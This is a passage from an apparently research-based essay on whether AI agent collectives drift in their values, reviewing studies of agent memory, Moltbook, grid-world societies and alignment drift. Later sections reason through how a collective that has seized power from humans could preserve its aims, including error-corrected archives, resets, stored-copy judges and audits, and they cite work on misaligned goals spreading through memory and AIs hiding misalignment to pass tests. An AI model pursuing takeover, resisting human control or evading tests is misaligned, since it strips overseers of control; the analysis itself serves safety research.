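Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, show that the same mechanism can produce useful behaviour. They had small open models talk to a character from one of five countries, who granted a request only if the model followed local customs that nobody had explained to it. A judge model scored each conversation. In one version, the model wrote down general rules after a conversation, such as presenting a business card with both hands, and read the relevant ones before the next. Although the weights stayed fixed, memory generally helped the models follow the customs, and rules written after a whole conversation carried over to new situations. But following the customs helped the models reach a goal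 they already had, so they may have learned manners without acquiring any new value.

### Long working sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied what happens when nobody is trying to change the model. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with AI coding agents. One session, which they tested on 23 models, had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

Asking a model about itself during a session could affect the rest of the session, so the researchers saved the conversation at various points, asked a question in a copy and then discarded the copy. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler text of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model typically said after filler that it had no preferences, but after a coding session it might choose Python and explain why.

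Seventeen of the 23 models fell by at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely an answer matched the usual assistant manner. The drop often appeared by the first point tested and then stayed about the same size. One short exchange reminding the model how to behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Excerpts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect to the real history, so the models were probably responding to the general kind of conversation.

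A shift that appears at once and goes no further isn't cumulative, and a collective could presumably reverse it by repeating the reminder. However, the context in each test was only about 30,000 characters long, too short to hold thousands of steps. A model that could read the whole session might have shifted further. The test also measured how models talk, and a model that stops saying "I have no preferences" hasn't necessarily acquired any.

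### Two studies of Moltbook

Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another, seems a good place to look for drift among agents that meet freely. Two studies of its first weeks appear to disagree.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 148,000 agents over one month and reported that they developed shared norms, objected when others broke them, and moved away from the personas in their profiles, especially after receiving many upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that individual agents hardly changed in response to one another.

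Both studies used the same program to turn posts into lists of numbers and measure how similar their meanings were, but they compared different things. Feng and colleagues compared agents' writing with their profiles. For agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But the median similarity between a profile and text by a randomly chosen agent was 0.491, only slightly below the first-day average. The agents' writing had little to do with their profiles even at the start, so the decline shows little loss of persona.

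The result about upvotes has a similar weakness. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their profile after their most popular post than before it, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. This doesn't show that popularity caused the drop, because similarity was declining anyway. Also, 57% of all posts on the site were machine-readable orders for a digital token, and agents published 356,389 of them on a single day in February. These orders resemble almost no agent's profile, so an agent that began trading would seem to lose its persona.

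Li and colleagues used a better test for the effect of approval. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were more like the popular posts in that group than the unpopular ones. They then repeated the calculation with the scores randomly shuffled. The real scores predicted the agent's later posts no better than the shuffled ones. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it.

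The evidence of norms is still consistent with this. Feng and colleagues found recognisable patterns of posting in 130 of 189 communities, but a community can have its own style without changing any of its members. Agents with similar instructions may join the same community, and about 86% of agents took part in only one. More interestingly, of 886 posts discussing the token orders in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 objected to them. But disliking spam is unlikely to be a new value for a model trained on decades of internet forums.

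Moltbook also gave agents few chances to influence one another. Nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of comments were replies to other comments. Li and colleagues assume that no humans took part, but Feng and colleagues cite an analysis by Ning Li which found that humans had initiated many of the site's most famous episodes. The site is therefore weak evidence in either direction about a collective whose copies read and rely on one another's work.

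### Agents with assigned values

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 agents the profiles of real people from the World Values Survey. Each profile placed an agent on two scales for comparing cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. Each agent had about six conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept summaries of them.

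Using the stricter of two standards, another model judged that only 44% of the agents running on GPT-4o expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Few agents drifted after that (1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4% respectively).

The population still ended up far from its assigned values. The profiles put 10% of agents in the group with traditional and survival values, but 18% to 39% were in it by the end, depending on the model. Most of this shift must have happened at the start, when agents failed to adopt their profiles. It looks like the effect of a prior, since all three models moved in the same direction. In a smaller test without personal details such as age and occupation, about 70% of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents expressed their assigned values. Those details may have led the models to rely on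 what they had learned in training about such people.

The low drift figures are only limited evidence that the agents' values are stable. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two. A typical agent had about six conversations, so the first two made up about a third of its history, which would make later changes harder to detect. Values may also change little over so few conversations.

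### Societies with lasting records

The grid world in *TerraLingua* (2026) is closer to the takeover scenario because agents die and their writings remain. Each run began with 20 agents, which had to find food, could share or steal it, and could use energy to create offspring. They could also leave texts on the grid for others to read or edit. Agents lived for at most 100 time steps, while a run could last 3,000. All the agents used the same 32-billion-parameter model, based on DeepSeek R1. The researchers ran each version of the world five times.

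In one version, agents could write texts but not read them. They helped one another less and were more aggressive than in any other version. They also formed more communities, which were smaller. The weights and the other rules were the same, so access to earlier agents' writings probably caused these differences. However, there were only five runs, and another AI system classified the behaviour.

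Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. In the standard version, which gave agents little guidance, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When the prompt encouraged creativity, agents wrote nearly twice as many texts each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after about 108 steps.

The demands in the writings sometimes changed. In one run, a text ordered all agents to report to a command post. About a hundred steps later, other texts called for freedom from such orders, and then a new text threatened anyone who cooperated without permission. Some of the changes in these societies could have come from inherited personality descriptions instead. In most versions, each agent's prompt described its personality, and its offspring inherited an altered description. Descriptions that helped agents survive could spread even if no agent read the texts.

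In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared store of text and let them send one another messages, but each agent forgot everything after a single cycle of work. They prompted the agents to explore and play. Stored text gradually became corrupted and disappeared after about 16 cycles, so an idea could last longer only if agents kept rewriting it.

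The researchers ran this system ten times for 100 cycles, five times with each of two combinations of models. Invented names and themes lasted longer than the records in which they first appeared. The groups developed three different ways of keeping records. Some groups kept adding to a few long documents, some wrote a new set of files each cycle, and some created hundreds of descriptively named files that often nobody opened. All three appeared with each combination of models, so groups with the same weights and the same prompt developed different habits.

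This is the closest these experiments came to human cultures diverging on a shared genome. The differences were limited, though. Every group began to label files by cycle number, probably because the prompt mentioned it. The groups differed in their stories and filing, but the agents kept playing, as the prompt had asked, and nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to want something else.

### Why the results seem to conflict

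| Study | What it measured | How long | What steered the agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geng and colleagues | Stated views and choices of action | Ten rounds of debate, or one task | An opposing model, or assigned reading |
| Dabas and colleagues | Conduct: settings in software tools | One decision | Memories designed to cause drift |
| Liu and colleagues | Conduct in conversation | Three rounds of conversations | A social goal and a reputation score |
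| Ding and colleagues | Manner of answering | Sessions of up to thousands of steps | Human users |
| Feng and colleagues | Text of posts and comments | One month | Owners' instructions, upvotes and perhaps human intervention |
| Li and colleagues | Text of posts | A few weeks | The same |
| Atif and colleagues | Values expressed in conversation | About six conversations per agent | Assigned profiles |
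| *TerraLingua* | Actions and written texts | Up to 3,000 steps | The starting prompt, scarcity and inherited personalities |
| Jones and Hauert | Written texts and record keeping | 100 cycles | The starting prompt |

A collective can drift only if its copies respond to their records and changes to those records build up over time. In the notation p(· | w, m, x), the first condition concerns how strongly behaviour depends on m, and the second concerns how m changes when nobody outside the group is writing it.

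The experiments that found large effects mostly tested only how models respond to an opponent, books or memories that researchers supplied. The models changed, sometimes a lot. The studies that found little change mostly let agents produce their own text, which seldom pushed them strongly in any direction. A model could easily change its mind in half of all debates and still keep its views for years among copies of itself that never start a debate.

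The two groups of agents also differed in how much they read. Agents in the grid world read any text on the spot where they stood, and reading affected how they treated one another. On Moltbook, most posts went unanswered. A working collective would probably be more like the grid world, because its copies would have to read what earlier copies had done to continue a project.

None of the studies clearly measured aims. What a model writes is weak evidence of its aims because it can write in almost any voice. Its behavior is better evidence, but the quick check on the catalogue could come from a new preference for speed or from an old wish to please. An experimenter would have to change the circumstances and see which choices stayed the same to tell these apart.

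The evidence for step 5 is strong that frozen weights leave a good deal of room for different views and conduct, at least on questions where training left a model undecided, but weak that a collective's most important aims would change without outside pressure. Many of the models tested are also small or outdated, and newer ones could be easier or harder to change.

### What longer runs could show

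A better experiment would start perhaps twenty groups with the same weights and the same records, give them real work, and leave them alone for months. Because the weights are identical, any lasting difference between groups would have to come from their records, including chance differences in what each group wrote. Researchers could calculate FST for the groups' choices, as others have done for human societies.

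The length matters because different kinds of drift look alike at first. Suppose the groups divide a computing budget among several projects, and random changes add 4 units to the variance between groups each month. If nothing pulls the groups back, the variance grows steadily. But if the weights pull each group towards a default, so that each month its distance from the default shrinks to 60% of what it was, the existing variance shrinks to 36% before the new 4 units are added.

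| Months | Variance with no pull | Variance with a pull towards a default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 24 | 6.2 |

After six months, a researcher could tell groups that would keep diverging from groups that had nearly reached their limit, but after one month the two cases are identical.

Choices about a budget are also better evidence of aims than answers to a survey, because using resources for one thing leaves less for others. Suppose one group uses a fifth of its computing power on an archive that helps it find faults in its machines. The researchers could then provide a tool that finds faults better. If the group stops maintaining the archive, it valued the archive only as a way to find faults. If it keeps devoting computing power to years of storage that it no longer needs, it may have come to value the archive for its own sake.

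Researchers could save each group's state and question a copy of it, as in the coding study, so the questions wouldn't influence the group. They could also give one group's records to fresh copies and measure how much those copies had to read before they made the same choices. Comparison groups that could write records but not read them would show how much change came from chance alone.

Six months is much shorter than the ten thousand years of the takeover scenario, but a single line of copies could make about 13,000 handovers in that time if each copy worked for twenty minutes before handing over to the next. Humans have had only about 350 generations since early farming.

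## What drives cultures apart, and whether it would act on an AI collective

Until someone runs such an experiment, the causes of drift in human cultures may be the best guide to how an AI collective would change over ten thousand years. A collective of copies would face some of those causes and could prevent others.

| Process | Would a collective have it? | Could the collective remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
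| Isolation | Only if groups keep separate records or live far apart | Yes on Earth, but not between distant stars |
| Small founding groups | Yes, whenever a few copies start a new project or colony | Mostly, by giving them the whole archive |
| Turnover of generations | Not in the human sense, since all newcomers have the same training | No need |
| Conformity and enforcement of norms | Probably | Partly, or it could use them to protect its aims |
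| Competition between groups | Only if its own divisions compete | Yes, at some cost in efficiency |
| New technology and surroundings | Yes | Only by halting its own progress |

### Isolation and small beginnings

Isolation doesn't change anyone's values by itself, but it stops other groups from copying a change or correcting it. Copies that share one store of records would hardly be isolated, but a colony fifty light years away would be, because it would wait a century for a reply to any question.

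Chance also drives cultures apart when founding groups are small. A few settlers take only part of their society's customs with them. Lipo, DiNapoli and colleagues note in *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* (2021) that small, isolated populations have trouble keeping the full range of their cultural knowledge. AI colonists could take a complete archive, but chance would still affect whatever the archive didn't settle.

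Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this with groups of GPT-4o agents that had to agree on a name for something. In each round, one agent told another which name it would use. Tanaka models the listener's probability x of saying "Cat" rather than "Dog" as

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

where y is 1 if the listener hears "Cat" and 0 if it hears "Dog", and α is how strongly it adapts. If α is 0.2, an undecided listener that hears "Cat" once goes from 50% to 60%. It is then more likely to say "Cat" to another agent, so an accidental choice becomes evidence for everyone else.

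In groups of eight, the winning name varied from run to run. In groups of 800, a slight bias towards "Cat" outweighed chance, and "Cat" won consistently. A large collective's conventions would therefore probably follow the slight biases in its weights, while small outposts with the same weights could settle on different conventions by luck. However, names are much easier to change than aims, and these agents had no reason to prefer either name.

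### Turnover of generations

Human societies constantly replace their members. People form many of their attitudes when they are young and then mostly keep them, so a society's average view changes as people who grew up under different conditions replace the old. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, looked for this pattern in answers to 56 survey questions in eight countries. They calculated

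τ = variance explained by birth year alone / variance explained by birth year and survey year

A τ close to 1 means that each generation kept its views and change came from younger generations replacing older ones. This replacement explained more of the change on subjects people find hard to discuss than on less sensitive ones. Attitudes to homosexuality are a partial exception, because many adults seem to have changed their minds.

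The surveys sampled different people each time, so they can't show directly who changed. But *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, which uses repeated surveys of the same people, also concludes that most adults' attitudes are settled.

A collective with frozen weights would lack this source of change almost entirely, since its newcomers would all have the same training. This is a strong reason to expect stability if replacement is the main way human societies change their moral views. It would also fit Atif and colleagues' finding that agents drifted little over a few conversations.

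The collective would also escape some of the things that change adults' values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists war, famine, economic crisis, physical decline and events such as marriage and retirement. Copies don't go hungry or grow old, but they could still face a crisis that their first plans didn't cover.

### Conformity and enforcement

In Mesoudi's models, a little conformity was enough to keep neighbouring groups different, but no option in the basic model had a built-in advantage. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, added a bias that everyone shares, and over time it tended to override conformity.

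Suppose people choose how much of their income to give to a common fund. Each learner observes N other people and has a prior centred on u_p. Learners are also more likely to copy people whose choices pay well, and the best-paying choice is u_f. The group's average then settles at

u = (N u_f / v_f + u_p / v_p) / (N / v_f + 1 / v_p)

where v_f and v_p are small if the payoffs or the prior strongly favour one choice. The group's starting point doesn't appear in the formula. If the prior favours 20%, the payoffs favour 60% and both pull equally hard, every group ends up at 40%. Without any difference in payoffs, every group ends up at 20%.

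In the models, arbitrary differences between groups survived if groups rewarded people who followed the local norm or punished those who didn't. Among the Turkana, age mates beat men who avoid dangerous cattle raids. The Old Order Amish, who live surrounded by other Americans, shun members who break the community's rules.

Copies could easily do something similar. If they refused to use records that broke their group's rules, each copy would benefit from following those rules, whatever they were. Two groups with the same weights could then stay different for as long as each enforced its own rules. But a collective that began early enough could enforce its original aims in the same way.

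### Competition and new surroundings

Competition between groups may have favoured some values over others. According to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, conformity and punishment keep groups fairly uniform despite migration, so groups with more useful customs can outcompete others. *Why humans might help strangers* disputes this, partly because in some models conformity makes helpful behaviour less likely to evolve.

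A collective that has defeated all its rivals would face no such competition from outside, but it could still create competition among its own divisions. If divisions gained computing power by getting results, records that made copies care more about winning could spread. The collective could prevent this by fixing each division's share of computing power.

Keeping the world from changing would be much harder. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* describes how people must adapt to conditions they have created, such as crowded settlements and domestic animals. It also reports that social customs change faster than technology tied to the environment, possibly because many social arrangements work about equally well. An AI collective's engineering might likewise stay stable while its members' rules for dealing with one another drifted.

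### The case for stability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine many of these causes in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether institutions run by human-level AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They argue that such institutions could avoid most of what destabilised human ones.

One cause is the death of leaders. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. These cases may not be typical, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. In any case, AI leaders needn't age or die. Outsiders have ended other regimes or forced them to change, but a world government would have no outsiders unless it met aliens. New technology also changes values. Farming probably made people more willing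 to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop changing values once there was nothing important left to invent.

Digital storage makes exact copying easy. Suppose each stored copy of a file has a 1% chance of developing an error at a given position before the next check. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error at that position is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. If the copies are also kept in many different places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could destroy the file. The weights could therefore survive unchanged for millions of years, along with every note written by the first copies of the AI.

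Error correction protects the wording of records but not their accuracy, so it would preserve a bad summary as reliably as a good one. In an example from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), repeated summaries gradually change how strong a user's preference appears to be.

A deeper problem, which Forethought concedes, is that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI must learn about the world to act well in it. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them without any malfunction. Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI that wanted to protect forests would have to decide what protecting them meant if most trees grew in tanks.

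The report proposes giving the most power to the systems that have learned the least. An institution could reset its workers often and have copies with little experience supervise those with more. It could also test copies in simulated crises and put difficult questions to many of them at once. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that such measures could eliminate practically any internal source of drift the institution wanted to remove.

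All this concerns AI that shares its institution's goals. Forethought sets aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so applying its methods to a misaligned collective extends its argument. Error correction would work equally well for any file. The testing is less certain to carry over, because it requires knowing what the goals are. Forethought's institution can spend a long time studying its AI systems before relying on them, whereas a collective that has just seized power might understand its own aims poorly. But if the collective kept using copies of itself, it could avoid the hard problem of building new AI that shared its goals.

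### What a reset costs

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already proposed resetting emulations, which are software models of human brains. Each emulation would work briefly, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace it before its loyalties could change. Shulman expected groups of emulations that accepted such deletion to outcompete others. For example, they could save one member at its most alert and use a new copy for every short task.

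Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge everything they learn into one mind. Hanson also doubted that a large mind's values are separate from its other parts, and thought that finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of effort.

The point about merging is weaker for model copies with frozen weights, because they store what they learn in records that any other copy can read. But relying on records also makes resets less useful. The network is already the same at the start of every session, so a reset removes drift only if it also removes the records that caused it. A copy that reads no records may keep the original aims, but it won't know how to run a power station built after its weights were frozen.

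### The case for drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that living forever doesn't give anyone stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values greatly. Software can last forever too, yet it changes and decays. The software comparison is weak, since programs mostly decay because people alter them or the systems around them, and nobody alters frozen weights. The comparison with firms is better, because a firm can keep the same charter for a century while its staff learn that promotion depends on something other than following it.

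*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies Hanson's worry about modern human culture to AI. In his view, human cultures now change quickly, have become more alike, and face little selection, so their norms drift from what helps a society survive. Digital minds modeled on humans would inherit both their reluctance to change and their admiration for people who change the culture. But selection among digital minds would be much stronger, because making more of them would be so cheap that their wages would fall to subsistence level. They could then succumb to poverty as easily as people did several centuries ago.

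Hanson therefore suggests in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that capitalism among AIs might select strongly enough to end cultural drift. People could prevent this by protecting AIs from competition or by forcing them to keep human values.

Ending drift in Hanson's sense would not preserve a collective's aims. Cultures would stop moving away from what is adaptive, but they might have to change a great deal to do so. A reader objected that "adaptive" could mean several things, including profitable for an AI's owner and good at producing human descendants, and that AIs might adapt by cutting people out altogether. A misaligned collective would struggle to preserve its aims with or without competition. Competition among its copies would push their aims towards whatever won resources, but without competition, on Hanson's view, little would stop their norms from drifting.

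Selection can also act on what copies write. Redwood Research argues that long-term aims are especially likely to spread through shared memory because they give a copy a reason to influence later ones. Suppose ten copies in a million acquire an unusual aim. If each holder's notes pass the aim to an average of 0.9 copies in the next round, it will probably have disappeared after 50 rounds. If the aim motivates its holders to write more persuasively, raising that average to 1.1, nearly 1,200 copies will hold it by then, though a short test would probably miss the difference between the two rates.

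Redwood Research called this risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that an agent can carry out a misaligned goal that an earlier agent stored in memory, although they prompted the earlier agent to be misaligned.

The same mechanism could also favour stability. The aims that led to a takeover were probably long-term ones, so copies that held them would have just as much reason to pass them on. To replace them, a new aim would have to spread better than the founding aims, which nearly all the writers would hold at the start.

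### Drift that gets past the tests

The alignment drift hypothesis, which compares an AI's values to the heat in a warm pot, doesn't depend on any aim being good at spreading. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether repeated changes would eventually make an aligned AI misaligned even if developers kept removing systems that failed fixed, imperfect tests.

They simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how often they drifted and how easily tests could detect it. The tests removed many of the agents that drifted quickly, so the remaining population drifted more and more slowly. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of time. If it fell by 5 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it would fall by about another 5 between steps 100 and 1,000. The result depended heavily on the starting population. If few agents drifted slowly at the start, much more misalignment built up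 before the tests could slow it.

A collective of identical copies couldn't benefit from this in the same way. Its members would be equally prone to drift, so tests could remove bad records but couldn't select more stable copies.

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which models had to choose between obeying the law and preserving themselves. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed little drift. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned with fine-tuning and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Even a clear result would have been limited evidence about frozen weights, since fine-tuning changes them.

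The argument has another weakness, which they acknowledge. An AI that hides its misalignment well enough to pass the tests is also in a very particular state, so it isn't obvious why random changes should lead there. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either inaccurate or unproblematic. One commenter suggested that damage to a model's later training would mostly make it behave like the base model (the network before that training) rather than give it new goals.

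### An untouched copy as judge

Forethought's most promising tool for the collective is probably a judge that has never had a chance to drift. Suppose the copies that took over wanted above all to keep their data centres running and never let humans control them. They store a copy of the weights together with everything they were reading at the time, because the weights alone might produce different aims.

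Three thousand years later, some working copies propose to put a new population of minds in charge of the power grid. The minds run on computers but descend from scans of human brains. These copies say the minds aren't human beings. Other copies disagree, so the collective starts the stored copy and asks it to decide.

Before the judge can understand the question, it has to learn what the new minds are, how the grid works and what would happen if the collective refused. Someone must write the briefing, and the copies that know most about the subject are the ones making the proposal. They could accurately describe the new minds as "control software derived from biological data", in which case the judge may well approve, or as "people living in computers", in which case it will probably refuse.

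The briefing could also change the judge's preferences. In all eight models that Dabas and colleagues tested, stored preferences affected unrelated decisions, and in other experiments debates and books changed models' stated views. A judge that reads a thousand pages by copies that admire the new minds might come to admire them too.

Forethought suggests three signs that a judge's values have drifted:

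- Its wishes plainly contradict the original ones.
- A less informed copy that reads a short, accurate summary of its reasoning is confident that it has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- Its verdict depends on something that it agrees shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it read the arguments.

The collective could look for these signs by starting many copies of the judge and briefing each one differently. A majority vote among the copies would help only if they made their mistakes independently. If eleven judges each have a 20% chance of reaching the wrong verdict and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same slanted archive and err together, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. Identical copies with similar briefings would probably make many of the same mistakes.

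The collective could also give each judge ten more pages than the last and see where the verdict changes. If it changes after a page about how the new minds work, the judge has probably learned a relevant fact, whereas a change after an essay arguing that control by kind people isn't really control may mean the judge's aim has shifted. But the same page can contain both facts and persuasion. The least informed judge isn't always the most reliable, since it might reject a plan that the founders would have accepted once they understood it. Redwood Research notes that a monitor without a working copy's memories may fail to recognise a bad action.

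Unlike a human judge, one with frozen weights can start every case afresh, but the collective's aims can still drift through the rulings. If later judges must accept a ruling that the new minds aren't human, the next ruling can go a little further, and so on, even though every judge started out the same. If judges never see earlier rulings, they must study three thousand years of history for every case and may contradict one another.

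A very cautious collective could reject every proposal that raised such questions, or stop developing technology that might lead to them. Forethought thinks such stagnation could keep a civilisation stable on Earth for millions of years. It could also prevent the civilisation from leaving before the planet became uninhabitable.

### Constitutions and scriptures

People have mostly tried to keep their values unchanged for their descendants by writing them down, and scribes have sometimes copied the texts extremely well. The Great Isaiah Scroll from the Dead Sea caves is about a thousand years older than the medieval manuscripts behind modern Hebrew Bibles. It differs from them in many small ways but is recognisably the same book.

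Religious practice changed much more. Deuteronomy orders the stoning of a stubborn and rebellious son. The rabbis of the Talmud kept the text but interpreted it so narrowly that, according to one opinion, there had never been such a son and never would be.

Constitutions have had similar histories. In 1868 the United States guaranteed everyone the equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court allowed racially segregated railway carriages in 1896 and ruled against segregated schools in 1954, although the words of the guarantee hadn't changed. Germany's 1949 constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity. But such a rule works only while people accept the constitution that contains it. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions typically last only about 19 years.

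Forethought argues that AI could do better because a stored mind can answer questions, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. This would help people who are unsure what a text means, but not people who understand it and disagree with it. If Americans could consult James Madison, who owned slaves, they would learn more about what he meant by the Constitution, but they wouldn't let him decide whether slavery should be legal.

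### Wanting to stay the same

A stored judge likewise has power only if the working copies obey it. Forethought deals mainly with whether an institution could preserve its goals, not with how likely one is to try. A collective with a definite long-term aim would have a good reason to try, since successors with a different aim would do less to achieve it. But the copies in a collective might care mostly about their current tasks, or have an aim that allows for revision, such as doing whatever they would favour after more thought. They might then welcome changes that an outsider would call drift.

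The copies would also need to agree on what to preserve. Forethought warns that emulations of one person could conflict because each would want its own happiness. Copies of a model could have the same problem if each cared most about its own project. They could also disagree about what a shared aim means. In the case of the new minds, the founders might never have considered whether they objected to human beings in particular or to control by anyone else, and the copies might disagree about which it was.

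A collective wouldn't need perfect safeguards at first. Forethought points out that an institution could make itself stable enough for a few decades and use that time to develop better methods. However, it could then also preserve any drift that happened during those decades.

Finally, the copies would have to notice a change while they still wanted to reverse it. Suppose their aims move 1 point a year on some scale, and an annual audit reports any change of more than 5 points. The audit will never report a change if it compares each year with the one before, but if it compares each year with the founding copy, it will report one in the sixth year, when most copies may still prefer the original aims. If the change is first reported after a thousand years, the copies will have the new aims, and as much reason to protect them as the founders had to protect the old ones.
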